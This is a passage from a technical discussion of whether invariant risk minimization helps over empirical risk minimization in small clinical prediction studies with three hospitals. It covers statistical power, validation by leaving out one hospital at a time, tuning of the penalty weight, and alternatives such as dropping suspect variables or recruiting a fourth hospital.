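The columns for 20 variables use a significance level of 0.25% per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. Without this correction, 20 independent and perfectly stable variables would produce at least one false alarm in 64% of studies.

IRM does not run this test, but it also has to use differences between hospitals to distinguish stable from unstable variables. Suppose a rule is given which hospital should have the higher correlation and makes both kinds of error equally often. With a true difference of 0.2 and 100 patients per hospital, it would keep 24% of the unstable variables and discard 24% of the stable ones. If five of the 20 variables were unstable, it would keep about one of those and discard three or four useful variables. Requiring stronger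 evidence of stability would remove more of both kinds. IRM can also compare combinations of variables, so these error rates are not a strict limit on its performance, but it would then have to estimate more quantities from the same patients.

The problem is harder when few patients have the outcome. Suppose a laboratory value is half a standard deviation higher in patients with the outcome at one hospital and no higher at another. Detecting this difference between the hospitals takes about 490 patients per hospital if 15% have the outcome, but 250 if half do. Estimates for yes-or-no variables are also imprecise. If nine of a hospital's 15 patients with the outcome had a portable X-ray, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying proportion runs from 36% to 80%.

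Zhou and colleagues check diversity by measuring the range of each variable's correlations across sites, and the same noise affects this measure. With three hospitals of 100 patients each, a variable whose true correlation is the same at every site would still show an average range of 0.17 by chance. In their image experiments, the median range over learned features was 0.12 to 0.22 in the low-diversity settings, so a similar value here would not be evidence of diversity.

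Differences in event rates between hospitals can also distort this check. If at every hospital a variable averages one standard deviation higher in patients with events than in those without, its correlation with the outcome is about 0.21 where 5% of patients have events and 0.42 where 30% do.

### When an invariance method could help

An invariance method is most likely to work when the variables are separate measurements, few of them are spurious and the spurious ones differ strongly between hospitals. In simulations by Knight and colleagues with three environments of 500 samples each, their method, FILM, performed almost as well as a regression given the invariant variables in advance. But the one spurious variable had an extremely strong association with the outcome. In the logistic version, it was two, four or six standard deviations higher in samples with the outcome, depending on the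 environment.

Results on real data were less consistent. On the kidney data, FILM beat the pooled model, but CoCo, another invariance method, had an AUROC 0.12 lower than the pooled model in Illinois and 0.21 lower in Texas. Knight and colleagues attribute CoCo's poor performance to its need for some invariant variables to be known beforehand. With so few events, the choice of invariance method can matter more than the decision to use one.

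If the data are images and the model is a large network, IRM will probably not help. On Colored MNIST, IRM began to outperform ERM only somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 images, and a large network can easily memorise 300 images.

If the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, ERM already estimates the right target, and an invariance penalty adds noise without removing any bias. The data cannot reliably confirm this, because testing whether patients with the same measurements have the same risk at every hospital requires the same kind of comparison as the power calculation. Clinicians' knowledge of how each variable arises is better evidence.

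Where the model will be used also matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital can train a model on its own patients, which worked better than transferring a model in almost all their experiments. Here, 15 events per hospital are too few to realistically train separate models. But if only these three hospitals will use the model, and their practices stay the same, a shortcut that is stable across their patients can improve predictions.

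### Alternatives for 300 patients

**Removing suspect variables** requires no additional patients. If clinicians can rule out 12 of the 20 variables before anyone looks at the outcomes, the minimum falls from 1,698 patients to about 680. Dropping variables because they perform badly in the data does not lower the minimum, since the calculation of Riley and colleagues (2020) counts every candidate variable.

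The evidence is mixed on whether removing a spurious variable improves transfer. Zhang and colleagues used biased sampling to make patients' sex a spurious predictor. Leaving sex out clearly helped in the intensive-care data. On chest X-rays, ERM scored 0.640 without it and 0.669 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. A network may be able to infer sex from the image even when sex is not an input.

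Regularised ERM, such as ridge regression, is a sensible baseline, but it does not make 300 patients sufficient. Riley and colleagues (2020) explain that the amount of shrinkage must be estimated from the same small dataset. If the model looks excellent by chance, the estimated shrinkage tends to be too weak. Regularisation also does not distinguish stable variables from spurious ones.

**Reweighting or balancing** works only if the shortcut is known and enough patients contradict it. Suppose nine of the 45 patients with events have a certain device and 36 do not. Giving the two groups equal total weight reduces the effective number of events from 45 to 29. Group DRO, a related method, can work well when the groups reflect the spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they used regions or X-ray collections as the groups. With settings chosen on the training environments,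 group DRO scored 0.725 against 0.718 for ERM on pneumonia, and 0.856 against 0.879 on deaths in hospital.

**Pretrained features with a small classifier** are the most practical choice for images, because only the classifier has to be trained on the 300 patients. IRM succeeded with this design in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, but those used at least 70,000 training examples. A typical network supplies 512 or more features, so a small study must first reduce them to a handful without using the outcomes. Even ten coefficients require about 850 patients at an $R^2$ of 0.1. Pretraining does not remove shortcuts, since the features can still encode side markers or medical devices.

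Anchor regression brought only small gains in the large intensive-care study, and the strength of its penalty was hard to choose even with five training databases. It would be harder to choose with only three hospitals.

**Another hospital** is usually a better investment than more patients at the same three. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding more diverse environments when measured diversity is low. With 100 more patients to recruit, the options compare as follows:

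| | Now | 100 more patients at the same hospitals | 100 patients at a fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in correlation detectable between two hospitals, one variable | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Spurious dimensions that IRM can rule out in the linear model | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Results from leaving out one hospital at a time | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The fourth hospital should differ in the practices that create the suspected shortcut. One with the same equipment, treatment habits and coding rules would add patients but little diversity. If the main problem is random error in an ordinary model, both options add the same number of patients, and neither comes close to 1,698.

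### Validation with three hospitals

Randomly splitting the 300 patients tests the model only at hospitals it was trained on. The better test of transfer is to train on two hospitals, test on the third and repeat until each has been left out once. Each test then has 15 events. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends a formula for the standard error of the AUROC. With so few events, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.88. Narrowing the interval to the paper's suggested width of 0.1 would require about 710 patients at the left-out hospital, 107 of them with events.

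Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, is also hard to assess. Riley and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients, with about 43 events in each test. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30%. The hospitals in the example have a third as many events.

Holding out each of three hospitals in turn gives only three test results, however many patients each hospital has. Suppose the difference in AUROC between IRM and ERM has a standard deviation of 0.04 across the hospitals. The 95% interval for the average difference is then about ±0.10, even if the three results are treated as independent, which they are not because any two of the training sets share a hospital. Each tested model also trains on only two hospitals, so the test understates what IRM could do with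 data from all three.

A fair procedure for choosing the penalty weight needs at least four hospitals: two for training, one for choosing the weight and one for the final test. With three, only one is left for training, and the ERM solution for a single hospital already satisfies the IRM constraint.

Tuning and testing on the same hospital makes the result too optimistic. If five penalty weights were equally good and their scores at each hospital had a correlation of 0.8, the best of the five would look about 0.02 better than it is. That is as large as any difference between IRM and ERM that Zhang and colleagues found in clinical data without a planted shift. Fixing the weight in advance, or reporting the results at each hospital for the whole range of weights, is more honest.

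### A tie does not make ERM safe

The case for ERM in a small study is that random error is large and IRM may not reduce the bias. But ERM will still be biased unless the spurious correlations at the three hospitals happen to cancel out.

Suppose a spurious relationship shifts one coefficient by 0.2 on the log-odds scale per standard deviation of the variable. With 300 patients, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.16 under favourable conditions, so the bias is hard to distinguish from noise. With 3,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the bias accounts for 94% of the expected squared error. Enrolling more patients without adding different hospitals would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

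Validation at the three hospitals could easily miss an invariant model's advantage over empirical risk minimization. If the invariant model's true AUROC were 0.05 higher at each hospital, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.8, a test on the average difference would detect the advantage only about half the time. Even that calculation assumes that the size of the random error is known, and three results are too few to establish it.

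The three hospitals may also share a shortcut. If all of them insert chest drains before taking the X-rays in the dataset, models trained with ERM and IRM would both use the drain and perform well in validation, but could fail on untreated patients. Riley and colleagues (2020) require predictor values to be available at the intended moment of prediction. That rule would exclude the drain without any comparison between hospitals.
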